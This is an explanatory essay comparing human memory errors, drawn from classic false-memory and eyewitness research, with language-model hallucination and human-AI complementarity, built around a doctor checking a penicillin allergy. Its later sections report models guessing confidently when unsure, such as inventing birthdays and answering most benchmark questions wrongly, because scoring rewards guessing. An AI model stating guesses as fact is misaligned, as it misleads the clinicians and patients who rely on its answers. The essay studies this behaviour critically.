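# Human Memory Errors and AI Errors, and How People and AI Can Decide Better Together

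## Human recall, machine answers and what it means to combine them

People misremember, and AI systems that generate text produce false statements as fluently as true ones. Psychologists have studied human memory errors experimentally since the 1880s, while research on AI errors is much newer. Researchers also study whether a person and an AI system working on the same question judge more accurately together than the better of the two would alone.

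Suppose a doctor must decide whether to prescribe penicillin to a patient she last saw eight months ago. She remembers going through his allergies at that visit and finding none. A half-page AI-generated summary of his file also has nothing under "allergies".

*A scoping review of the potential for chart stimulated recall* covers a research method in which doctors discuss a past consultation with the patient's chart in front of them. Even with the chart, according to earlier work quoted in the review, doctors sometimes report "something having been done that really had not", because they reconstruct a course of events that makes sense. In one of the reviewed studies, the consultations had taken place no more than two weeks earlier, but the researchers still had to drop several charts because the doctors could not recall whether screening had come up.

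The summary can fail by leaving the allergy out. *OmitEHR* (2026) presents software that searches for gaps in AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Two board-certified clinicians each reviewed ten suspected omissions from each of 25 summaries, and in 24 of the 25 they both confirmed at least one omission that mattered clinically. Of the 250 suspected omissions, 141 were judged meaningful by at least one clinician but only 71 by both, so a count of a summary's omissions depends a good deal on who reviews it.

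It can also fail by adding something. A plausible but false or unsupported statement from an AI system is usually called a "hallucination", though some researchers prefer "confabulation". In *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025), two clinicians compared 104 summaries with the records behind them and found 97 factually accurate. The developers were testing their own system. Even if this figure and the one from *OmitEHR* came from the same system, they would not conflict, since a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still lack the line about penicillin.

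And the file itself may be wrong. Patients quoted in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* found operations in their notes that they said they had never had, gall bladder removal among them. A pianist who had gone to the doctor about hand pain found a note recording no hand pain. A perfectly faithful summary would repeat all of this. (The patients' corrections are recollections too, of course.)

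### How people remember

Psychologists divide remembering into encoding, when an experience enters memory; storage, while it stays there; and retrieval, when the person brings it back. The doctor's memory could have failed at any of these stages. Perhaps the phone rang while the patient mentioned his rash, or the detail faded over eight months, or it is still stored but nothing on the screen brings it to mind.

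Retrieving a memory differs from playing back a recording. In a classic study, the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people read an unfamiliar Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", and later write it down from memory. They shortened it and changed what did not fit their expectations. In *Remembering* (1932), he concluded that remembering is "an imaginative reconstruction, or construction", in which people rebuild the past from a few surviving details and a general framework of earlier experience, which he called a schema.

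Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that Bartlett's evidence never supported the common textbook claim that memory is always unreliable. Bartlett picked strange stories partly because he expected them to change in the retelling. He also recorded cases of very exact recall, including a woman who still recalled two proper names from the story about ten years after he first tested her. They think the experiments show only that recall is more schematic than people usually admit. Material that fits a schema well may survive almost unchanged.

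There is also some evidence that recalling an event can alter the memory of it. Most of the evidence reviewed in *Memory* (Schacter, 2013) came from nonhuman animals, with some consistent findings in people.

The most widely used catalogue of memory errors comes from *The Seven Sins of Memory* (1999), in which the Harvard psychologist Daniel Schacter sorted them into seven types, by analogy with the seven deadly sins.

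| Sin | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transience | Information becomes harder to reach as time passes | Hermann Ebbinghaus, testing himself on nonsense syllables, forgot fast at first and then more slowly |
| Absent-mindedness | Attention lapses during encoding or retrieval | Someone puts the car keys down while thinking of something else |
| Blocking | Stored information stays out of reach for a while | A name is on the tip of the tongue |
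| Misattribution | A memory attaches to the wrong time, place or person | A crime victim identifies a man whose face she had in fact seen on television |
| Suggestibility | Somebody else's remark or leading question enters the memory | People see slides of a car at a stop sign, hear a question that mentions a yield sign, and remember a yield sign |
| Bias | Present knowledge and beliefs reshape the past | People trying in 1982 to recall the political attitudes they had reported in 1973 gave answers closer to their 1982 attitudes |
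| Persistence | An unwanted memory keeps coming back | A trauma survivor cannot stop reliving the event |

Schacter (2022), in *Memory Sins in Applied Settings*, calls transience, absent-mindedness and blocking sins of omission, in which a person fails to remember something. The other four are sins of commission, in which a memory is present but wrong or unwanted. Sins of commission are usually the harder problem for anyone relying on another person's recall. A doctor who cannot remember a detail knows that she should look in the file, but a doctor with a false memory (a recollection of something that did not happen, or happened differently) believes it is real, so nothing prompts her to check.

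The television case in the table shows that a vivid memory can be linked to the wrong event. The man the victim identified was Donald Thomson, a memory researcher who was giving a live television interview at the time of the rape. She had been watching him just before the attack, and she remembered his face accurately and in detail but mistook it for her attacker's. Our doctor could innocently make the same kind of mistake by remembering a real conversation about allergies but attributing it to the wrong patient.

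Schacter argues that the sins are by-products of features that make memory useful, not design faults. Forgetting clears away old phone numbers, and keeping the gist of an event rather than its details is an efficient way to store it. His update of the list, *The seven sins of memory* (2022), reports growing experimental support for this view, strongest for misattribution. Philosophers similarly distinguish ordinary error from illness. In clinical psychology, confabulation means filling a gap in memory with invented material without intending to deceive. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* treats confabulation as a sign of malfunction, and ordinary misremembering as something that happens now and then even when memory works properly.

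### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a short word, part of a word or punctuation mark) across an enormous body of writing. Developers then train the model further to give answers that people find useful, but it still generates text in the same way.

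Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software selects a token, either the most probable or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the end of the text. Then the whole computation runs again on the slightly longer text. The probability of a complete answer is therefore a product of many small steps:

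P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where each x is a token and everything also depends on the user's question. Suppose the summary has reached the words "Drug allergies:". The model might give "none" a probability of 0.7 and "penicillin" 0.2 (invented numbers). If the software selects "none", that word is now part of the text, and the following tokens will tend to fit it. Nothing in this loop compares the sentence with the patient. A false statement comes out of exactly the same procedure as a true one, which is why it reads just as smoothly.

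The 0.7 and the 0.2 come from the model's weights and its context. The weights hold what the model learned in training, including grammar, medical knowledge and the fact that most files list no allergies, but they do not store it as a list of facts with sources attached. The context is the text the model is currently processing, which here includes the instructions, the patient's file and the part of the summary already written. Systems that search the web or a database before answering add what they find to the context.

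Attention connects the next token to the context. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) describes it as a form of retrieval by content. The model computes a query for the current position, compares it with a key for every earlier token, and takes a mixture of the values stored with those tokens, weighted by how well each key matches. Some attention components find an earlier passage that resembles the current one and copy what came after it. If the file contains "Allergies: penicillin (rash, 2009)", this is how "penicillin" should get into the summary. If the match is weak, the model's trained weights still give a probability for every possible next token, and the model fills in the answer for a typical patient.

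This makes it hard to tell from an answer alone where it came from. Cao and colleagues avoid this problem by inventing facts of the form "The person is in the location", which exist only in the context, so a model cannot answer correctly from training. Medical files don't separate the two sources this clearly. A diabetic patient's drug list is much like those of other diabetic patients, so a model could get most of it right without using the file.

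The same problem turns up in definitions. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) counts a claim as a hallucination if neither the input nor medical knowledge supports it. That definition suits a question about dosage, but only a patient's file can show whether he is allergic to penicillin. By that definition, the written reasoning of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded, contained hallucinations in 7.7% of cases, and that of three openly available models in 23% to 28%. Another language model identified the hallucinations. Experts agreed with 97% of those it flagged, but that figure doesn't measure how many it missed.

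A model's weights are roughly like human long-term memory, and its context is like a file open on the desk. But recalling something may change what a person remembers next time, whereas producing an answer does not change a model's weights, and this difference matters for Bartlett's account.

### Better than the person, or better than both

Suppose the doctor and the AI system each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about patients. Working alone, the doctor is right on 70 and the AI on 80. When she answers with the AI's advice, she is right on 76.

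She does better with the AI than without it, which is augmentation. But she would have done better still by copying every one of its answers, so there is no complementarity (some researchers call it synergy), which requires the person and the AI together to be more accurate than the better of the two alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition in terms of error. The team's loss must be smaller than min(L_H, L_AI), the smaller of the human's loss and the AI's. Her loss is 0.30, the AI's is 0.20 and the pair's is 0.24, so the pair does not meet the condition. A study that only compares doctors with and without AI would show the six-point gain but not that the pair was four points less accurate than the AI alone.

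To see where the 24 remaining errors come from, suppose the doctor and the AI are both right on 58 questions and both wrong on 8. Only the doctor is right on another 12, and only the AI is right on the other 22. If she gives up her correct answer on 6 of the 12, she is over-relying on the AI, which means following its advice when it is wrong. If she keeps her wrong answer on 10 of the 22, she is under-relying on it, which means rejecting its advice when it is right. Those 6 and 10 errors, plus the 8 shared ones, make 24. Telling her to trust the AI more would reduce the 10 and probably increase the 6. The overlap between two judges' errors also limits how accurate any pair can be.

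The doctor cannot do this sorting while she is making the decision. As Ferrario and colleagues point out, complementarity can be measured only once somebody knows the right answers, and if she knew them she would not need the advice. She has only her own confidence and whatever confidence the AI system displays. How useful these are depends on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so that of the answers given at 80% confidence, 80% are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. A system can have one without the other. If the AI in the example gave all 100 answers at 80% confidence, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the doctor could not tell from its confidence which 20 to doubt. A system that gave every right answer at 60% confidence and every wrong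 one at 55% would be badly calibrated, but far more useful to her once she had noticed the pattern.

Complementarity also has limits as a goal. It is a relative standard, so a person and a machine that both judge poorly can meet it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. Ferrario and colleagues also object that it counts a tiny gain in accuracy the same as a large one, however much extra time and checking the gain requires. Choosing between the person's answer and the machine's is only one way to combine them. The pair can also reach an answer that neither gave at first, for instance by averaging their estimates.

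No single kind of study can show what the doctor should do with her memory and her half-page summary. In experiments on recall, researchers know what happened, or have good evidence of it, so they can count errors and vary their causes. It is harder to establish how often the same errors occur in ordinary life. Theory addresses why language models produce falsehoods, and benchmarks measure how often they do so on a fixed set of questions, but the models change quickly. Giving people and models the same memory test shows whether their errors form similar patterns, though similar patterns can have different causes.

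Mathematics can establish what a person and an AI could achieve together, given how accurate each is and how far their errors overlap. Controlled experiments test whether real people achieve it, and the best ones measure the person alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same cases. Field studies in screening clinics, endoscopy rooms and courts test whether the results hold up with real cases and busy staff. These studies often don't measure the AI alone, and without that measurement they can demonstrate augmentation but not complementarity.

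## How often and why human recall is wrong

To count memory errors, a researcher needs a record of what happened, and most everyday events leave none. Bartlett could compare recollections with the text of his story, but Roediger and McDermott (1995) note in *Creating False Memories* that he published only sample recollections and no totals. Later researchers could count errors because they controlled the event by writing a word list, filming an accident or inventing a childhood outing. Their reported error rates range from about 5% to over 80%, largely because they counted different things.

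### Word lists with a word missing

Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott read six lists of twelve words aloud to 36 students. One list was *table, sit, legs, seat, soft, desk, arm, sofa, wood, cushion, rest, stool*. People associate all of these words with *chair*, which was not on the list. After each list, the students had two and a half minutes to write down the words they remembered, and were told not to guess.

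The students recalled 65% of the words they had heard. They also wrote down the missing word after 40% of the lists, about as often as they recalled a word from the middle of a list. They wrote down other wrong words after only 14% of the lists, so they weren't guessing freely. On a recognition test a few minutes later, they accepted 86% of the words they had heard, 84% of the missing words and 2% of unrelated new words. They were "sure" they had heard 58% of the missing words.

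In a second experiment, 30 other students heard sixteen lists of fifteen words, and false recall rose to 55%. This time, for each word they accepted on the recognition test, the students also said whether they remembered hearing it or just knew it had been there. Trying to recall a list before the test made the error more common and more vivid. When students had tried to recall the list, they accepted 81% of the missing words and claimed to remember hearing 72% of those. When they had done arithmetic instead, they accepted 72% of the missing words and claimed to remember hearing 53% of those.

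Psychologists call this the DRM procedure, after James Deese, who devised it in 1959, and Roediger and McDermott. (Researchers now give similar lists to language models.) Deese wanted to know why only some lists produced the error. He measured how often the words on each list made other people think of the missing word. This frequency predicted false recall very well, with a correlation of .87. One of his lists, built around *butterfly*, produced no false recalls.

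Roediger and McDermott took nearly all of their first six lists from Deese's most effective ones. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott, in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, later tested 36 lists designed to produce the error and found large differences between them. The 40% therefore applies only to the first six lists. Other lists can give a higher figure, as those in the second experiment did, or a lower one, as the *butterfly* list did.

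### Spreading activation and gist

One explanation, called spreading activation, treats memory as a network of concepts in which activating one concept partly activates its neighbours. Hearing *bed* activates *sleep* a little. After *rest*, *awake*, *tired*, *dream* and ten more such words, *sleep* may be as active as the words on the list, and the person takes this as a sign that they heard it. This explanation fits Deese's correlation and an experiment by Douglas Hintzman, cited by Roediger and McDermott. In that experiment, people falsely recognised a new word about 8% of the time when the list had no words from its category, and around 35% of the time when it had five.

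Leftover activation explains the vividness less easily. It should make a word feel familiar, but the students said they remembered hearing it. Roediger and McDermott suggest that the students may have thought of *sleep* while the tape was playing and later mistaken their own thought for the speaker's voice.

Reyna, Corbin and colleagues describe another explanation, fuzzy-trace theory, in which people form separate memories of exact wording (a verbatim trace) and of meaning (a gist trace). Someone who has lost the verbatim trace of the list may still have the gist, "words about sleep", and *sleep* fits that gist. The theory also explains two surprising findings. False memories can outlast true ones because gist lasts longer than wording, and some false memories become more common as children grow up and get better at extracting gist.

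The two explanations are compatible, and both could apply to a doctor. If she remembers only that a visit was routine, she may answer "no allergies" because that fits a routine visit.

The near tie between 84% and 86% may be partly due to the test. Brainerd and Reyna point out that earlier experiments asked only whether a word was old. When they also asked whether it was new but similar to the words on the list, people's memory for the missing words looked quite different from their memory for the listed words.

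### Misleading questions

Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer found that a single word in a later question can change what people report. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), they showed 45 students short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into", "collided with", "bumped", "hit" or "contacted" each other. The average estimate was 40.5 miles per hour with "smashed into" and 31.8 with "contacted".

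The students might have taken the verb as a hint about what speed to give, without remembering the crash differently. So Loftus and Palmer showed another film to 150 students. They asked 50 of them the "smashed" question, 50 the "hit" question and 50 nothing about speed. A week later they asked everyone about broken glass, though the film had shown none. In the "smashed" group, 16 students said they had seen some, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the group with no speed question. The stronger verb more than doubled the number of students who made the error, but 34 of the 50 who heard it still answered correctly.

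Psychologists call this the misinformation effect, and they have argued about what happens to the original memory. In *Misleading Postevent Information and Memory for Events* (1985), Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza showed people slides of a theft that included a tool, such as a hammer, and then gave some of them a text that mentioned a screwdriver instead. These people did worse than people who had read a neutral text when choosing between a hammer and a screwdriver, but about as well when choosing between a hammer and a wrench. The second result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the screwdriver had replaced the hammer in memory. In the first test, some people had probably never noticed the tool, or had forgotten it, and took their answer from the text.

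Still, people don't always know they are doing this. *Two Mechanisms of Constructive Recollection* cites experiments in which people claimed to recollect specific features of an event that they had encountered only in a misleading account of it. The usual explanation is a failure of source monitoring, the process of judging where a remembered detail came from. People have to infer the source because memories don't reliably include it. Carpenter and Schacter (2022), in *Flexible Retrieval*, suggest that the flexibility that lets people link separate episodes and draw new conclusions may also lead them to assign a detail of one event to a related one.

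*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) reports that misleading details from AI can also increase false memories in witness interviews.

### Implanted childhood events

Implantation studies test whether suggestion can produce a memory of a whole event. Researchers tell adult volunteers that relatives have described several events from the volunteers' childhood. The researchers have made up one of these events, and the family usually confirms that, as far as they know, it never happened. Over two or three interviews, typically within a week, the volunteers try to remember all the events, often by picturing them.

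Published rates of false memory among healthy young adults range from 0% to 65%. Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016) suspected that much of this spread came from differences in scoring. Some research teams counted anyone who claimed to remember the invented event, while others required new details or a high enough self-rating. *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies* therefore rescored the final interview transcripts of 423 people from eight studies by one set of rules. The invented events included a hot air balloon ride, trouble with a teacher and spilling punch on the bride's parents at a wedding.

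| Category | What the transcript showed | Share of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | No sign of accepting the event | 36.2% |
| Accepted | Some belief that it happened, without enough to count as remembering | 23.0% |
| Rejected | Vivid images, but the person denied having a memory | 10.4% |
| Partial false memory | Moderate acceptance, with some imagery and some added detail | 8.5% |
| Full false memory | Moderate acceptance, imagery and added detail | 10.8% |
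| Robust false memory | High acceptance, with at least moderate imagery and added detail | 11.1% |

The headline figure of about 30% combines the last three rows. Counting only full and robust memories in the same transcripts gives 22%, while adding mere acceptance to the headline figure gives 53%. The rate also depends on the procedure. It was 46% when the suggestion included personal details and an imagination exercise, but no photograph of the event.

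A person can believe that an event happened without recollecting it, as everyone does with their own birth. A volunteer who says "I remember" may also just be going along with the interviewer, so Scoboria and colleagues left such statements out of their definition.

The same issue arose with a much-publicised experiment by Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter. *Constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime* (2015) reported that 70% of the volunteers in its crime condition came to remember an invented offence from their teens. Critics replied that the scoring had counted false beliefs as false memories. When they separated the two, the rate of false memories fell below a third.

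Source monitoring offers one explanation for why the procedure works. People usually have some sense of the effort of inventing an image, which helps them recognise it as imagined. Picturing the event repeatedly makes the image more detailed, and hearing that a parent vouched for the event may lower a person's standard for accepting the image as a memory.

*Psychologists implant false beliefs to understand how human memory fails* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment that did not involve participants' parents. Mara Georgiana Moldoveanu and colleagues surveyed people about their childhoods and a week later told 103 of them that they had experienced an event they had denied in the survey. Up to 52% came to believe the event had happened when it was a plausible one-off, such as losing a toy, compared with 10% when it was a near-drowning. False memories were rarer, at 9% to 16% before participants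 tried to imagine the event, or two to four people in each group of 22 to 30. Some of the believers may really have lost a toy and forgotten it when they filled in the first survey.

### Ordinary recall checked against a record

The best-known check on real testimony was unplanned. In June 1973 John Dean, President Nixon's former counsel, described dozens of meetings to the Senate committee investigating the Watergate break-in. He had kept no diary and used newspaper clippings to help him remember. The committee then learned that Nixon had secretly taped everything in his office. *John Dean's Memory* (Neisser, 1981) compared Dean's testimony about two of the meetings with the published transcripts of the tapes.

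Dean's account of the first meeting, nine months earlier, was mostly wrong. He said Nixon had begun by praising his handling of the case, and that he had warned Nixon the cover-up might unravel. Nixon did not praise him in the opening minutes, and Dean told him that "nothing is going to come crashing down". Neisser thinks Dean was trying to be honest but remembered the meeting as it should have gone.

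Dean did much better on the first hour of the second meeting, when he delivered a report he had prepared beforehand. One of the meeting's most striking moments was when Nixon said, several times, that he could get a million dollars to pay off the burglars. But Dean placed this eight days too early, and said he could "very vividly recall" Nixon rolling back his chair as he said it.

Dean was still right that there was a cover-up and that Nixon knew about it, and right about who else was involved. Neisser coined the term "repisodic" for a memory that seems to be of one episode but represents a series of repeated events. He studied only one ambitious man and two conversations, and he guessed that Dean reconstructed more than most people would. But his distinction matters for the penicillin question. The senators mainly needed the general picture, whereas a doctor can have an accurate general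 picture of her patient and still be wrong about the one drug.

*The Truth Is Out There* (Diamond, Armson and Levine, 2020) tested the accuracy of recall without trying to induce errors. Participants either went through a mask-fitting procedure that was compulsory for hospital staff or took an audio-guided art tour. Between two days and two years later, they described the event in as much detail as they could. Of the details that could be verified, 93% to 95% were correct. Age and delay reduced how much people recalled but not how accurate it was. Diamond's article *How accurate is our memory?*, in TheScienceBreaker, reports that academics the team surveyed, including memory scientists, had expected more than half of the details to be wrong.

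According to the article, 76% of the participants made at least one error, which is consistent with the low error rate per detail. If each detail independently has a 6% chance of being wrong, someone who gives 23 details has a chance of 1 − 0.94²³, or about 76%, of getting at least one wrong. A long and mostly accurate account will therefore often contain a mistake.

The participants also left out most of the experience, recalling about 25% of it at best, according to the Association for Psychological Science. They chose what to mention and presumably left out much of what they were unsure of. A doctor who has to answer a specific question about allergies can't choose her details. Baycrest, a Toronto research centre, describes a related study by Diamond and Levine in which older adults were also worse than younger ones at remembering the order of events.

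A third approach uses stories, as Bartlett did, but on a much larger scale. In *The "Naturalistic Free Recall" dataset*, Raccah, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 229 people listen to two stories each, about 8 to 13 minutes long, and retell them aloud straight afterwards. In *Understanding spontaneous false memory in the naturalistic recall of narratives*, Chen, Raccah and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to match each sentence of a retelling to an event in the story and to mark distortions of the story and details with no basis in it. They call the invented details confabulations, though their volunteers were not patients. On a sample that people also scored, agreement was 0.73 between GPT-4o and the human raters and 0.72 among the raters themselves.

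The full analysis, *Distinct paths to false memory revealed in hundreds of narrative recalls*, found that distortions were more common for events that resembled typical story patterns, and invented details were more common for events that were surprising given what came before. The first result seems close to Bartlett's idea of schemas. The second suggests that people sometimes invent material around a part of the story they did not expect.

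A signed review of the preprint, published in *Open reviews* (2026), questions whether two statistical patterns show two separate mental mechanisms, especially since the two kinds of error were defined to be different and sometimes occurred together. The reviewer also doubts the measure of typicality, which averages an event's similarity to a huge collection of stories. An event could score high just by being bland. GPT-4o may match people at rating errors, but the human raters agreed with each other only about 60% to 70% of the time on some kinds of error.

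### When confidence is a guide

In the DRM experiments, people's confidence distinguished list words very well from unrelated words, but rather poorly from related words that had been left off the list. Dean also became more definite under hard questioning, but not more accurate. Findings like these encouraged the view that a witness's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

John Wixted and Gary Wells revised that view in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (2017), a review of research on police line-ups. They concluded that when police run a line-up properly, a witness who is highly confident at the first identification is usually right, and a hesitant witness is much more likely to be wrong. A proper line-up contains only one suspect, who does not stand out from the others. The officer running it does not know which person is the suspect, and warns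 the witness that the offender may not be there. The witness states how confident they are immediately, before anyone reacts.

This is consistent with the DRM results, because confidence is a poor guide where a wrong answer fits the person's memory as well as the right one does. Researchers choose the missing word in a DRM list because it fits the other words well. In a fair line-up, an innocent suspect has no special resemblance to the offender, so a strong feeling of recognition is good evidence.

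Feedback can also distort a witness's confidence. In *"Good, You Identified the Suspect"* (1998), Wells and Amy Bradfield showed people a video of a gunman and then a set of photographs that did not include him. Every participant picked someone, so all of them were wrong. The researchers told some of them that they had identified the suspect. Compared with people who were told nothing, they later said they had been more certain when they chose, had seen the gunman better and had paid closer attention.

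Something similar happens in real cases. For his book *Convicting the Innocent* (2011), law professor Brandon Garrett reviewed the trial records of people whom DNA evidence later cleared. In more than half of 161 trials that relied on a mistaken eyewitness, the witness had earlier been unsure, or had picked someone else or nobody, but was certain by the time of the trial.

Our doctor's confidence is probably most informative before she opens the AI summary. If the summary matches what she remembers, she may feel surer than her memory warrants, like a witness who has just been told he picked the right man.

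### Error rates outside the laboratory

An overall error rate for everyday recall would have to be an average over situations:

P(error) = Σ P(situation) × P(error | situation)

The experiments estimate the second factor for situations that the researchers created. They provide almost no evidence about the first factor, how often such situations occur in ordinary life.

Word-list experiments are good for finding what causes memory errors, because researchers can replace one word and see how the error rate changes. They show that closely related material can produce confident false memories within minutes, even in healthy students who are trying not to guess. Their error rates don't apply to memory in general, because researchers chose the lists to produce false memories.

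Implantation studies come closer to real interviews and therapy. Their rates apply to people under repeated suggestion from someone they trust, and the participants in the eight studies were mostly students aged around 20. *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought* (2025) warns psychologists against overstating how far such findings generalise, and notes that completely false memories are not easy to implant. But even a rate of 22% is high enough to matter in court when a person has been under sustained suggestion.

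The 5% to 7% of details that Diamond, Armson and Levine found to be wrong is the closest figure here to an everyday error rate. It applies when people freely describe a distinctive event, with no leading questions and no similar events to confuse it with. A doctor, by contrast, may ask about allergies a dozen times a day, in almost the same words each time. Her memory that the patient had no allergies is also hard to tell apart from having forgotten that he mentioned one.

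## How often and why language models state falsehoods

A language model often gives an answer even when it doesn't know the correct one, unlike a doctor who knows she has forgotten a detail. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

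The paper, mostly by researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, attributes false statements to two stages of a model's development. Pretraining, which fits the model to a very large body of text, makes some errors statistically unavoidable. Developers then tune and compare models using tests that reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in April 2026, with an added experiment.

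### A minimum error rate after pretraining

A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining. It could in principle avoid all falsehoods by answering every question with "I don't know" or by copying out random passages from error-free training data. But either way, it would be very bad at predicting ordinary language, which is what pretraining rewards.

For models that predict language well, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate by comparing writing with a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the same source as the training data, and half are plausible falsehoods picked evenly at random. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. If there are |E| plausible falsehoods, a probability above 1/|E| counts as a verdict of "valid".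 The result is:

err ≥ 2 × err_test − |V|/|E| − δ

Here, err is the share of the model's own output that is false, err_test is the share of test statements it misjudges, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration in a weak sense, as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and how often those statements occur in the source.

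The factor of 2 comes from the two ways to misjudge a statement. The first is to put a falsehood above the cut-off. That falsehood makes up more than 1/|E| of the model's output but only half of 1/|E| of the test, so it counts at least twice as much in the output. The second is to put a valid statement below the cut-off, which means the model has given it too little probability. If δ is small, the total probability the model gives to statements below the cut-off is still about right. Valid statements there can receive at most |V|/|E| in total, so the rest goes to false ones.

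Suppose the training data never mention a certain person's birthday. Of the 365 possible dates, one is true and 364 are false. With no pattern to learn from, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as false and gets the true half of the test wrong, an error rate of 0.5. The bound is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0, or 99.7%. The model actually generates a false date at a rate of 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

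Grammar and spelling follow patterns, so a model can get them right in new sentences, but birthdays follow no such pattern. To estimate how many birthdays are missing from the training data, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting is of a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are the only mention of that person's birthday, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may reproduce those single mentions perfectly, but they indicate how many other birthdays never appeared in the data.

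The full bound for such arbitrary facts holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples that are single mentions, N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With 100 million examples and s at 20%, the minimum is about 18%, less δ. With one million examples it is only about 8%, so the simple 20% rule needs a lot of data.

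The proof assumes that the training data contain no falsehoods and that each correct answer is random, unrelated to the others, and can be written in only one way. It also assumes that people ask about each fact as often as the training data mention it. Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher where the data contain mistakes or the same fact can take many forms. The minimum does not apply to a model that says "I don't know" much more often than its training data do, because δ is then large.

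### Objections to the proof

Kalai and Vempala had proved a similar result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, but without questions or "I don't know" answers. *Innovation* (2026) notes that this earlier framework doesn't define truth independently of the training data. If a model's training data come from Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even a true one. The 2025 version avoids this by letting its user decide which statements are errors, though it still assumes perfect training data.

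Single mentions also don't explain why models often invent references, some of which have ended up in court filings. Books and articles usually appear in many places, such as reference lists and their writers' web pages, so few of them should be single mentions. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues accept this and suggest that a neural network may be a worse store of titles than a database. These errors don't contradict the bound, which is only a minimum, but they mean that models can get a fact wrong even if it appears many times in the training data.

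*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that the main limit is recall, and that a model may have stored a fact but still fail to produce it when asked, like a person with a name on the tip of their tongue. If so, more training data would help less than the single-mention account suggests.

Some errors come from how a model processes text, not from missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 all ten times it was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The model processes tokens such as "EEP", not letters. A related model that spelled the word out first got the right answer, 1.

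The proof also explains little about finished products. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described the work as "entirely theoretical", although the *Nature* version cites a follow-up study that largely confirmed the link between single mentions, calibration and errors. Kalai and colleagues claim only that base models must hallucinate. A program that used a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. This leaves the question of why finished models don't decline to answer more often.

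### Tests that reward guessing

Most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave a little.

Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions from OpenAI, show the effect. OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than the company's GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost every question and gets over three quarters of those wrong. GPT-5-mini declines many questions and makes far fewer errors.

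Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty in the question. The instructions would give a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive only when the model's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t. At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, so a guess at 60% confidence is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model should decline to answer. Under right-or-wrong grading, the same guess is worth +0.6. With the penalty, an answer at 90% confidence is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6, so the model should still give it.

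Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, because a wrong answer about penicillin does more harm than one about a footballer. People also rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, as the *Nature* version acknowledges. A model that follows a stated penalty might therefore still guess in ordinary use.

It is easy to show that most benchmarks reward guessing, but much harder to show how much of today's guessing they cause. The *Nature* experiment gave different instructions to models that were already trained. A direct test would train copies of the same model under each scoring rule and compare them.

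OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that models can still avoid hallucinating by declining to answer.

### Errors from the weights

*Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* separates factuality hallucinations, which contradict the real world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's instructions or the text supplied. For example, a summary of a patient's file has a factuality problem if it gets a standard dose wrong. It is unfaithful if it reports no allergies when the file lists a penicillin allergy. It is also unfaithful if it calls the patient's rash mild when the file doesn't describe the rash, even though that may be true.

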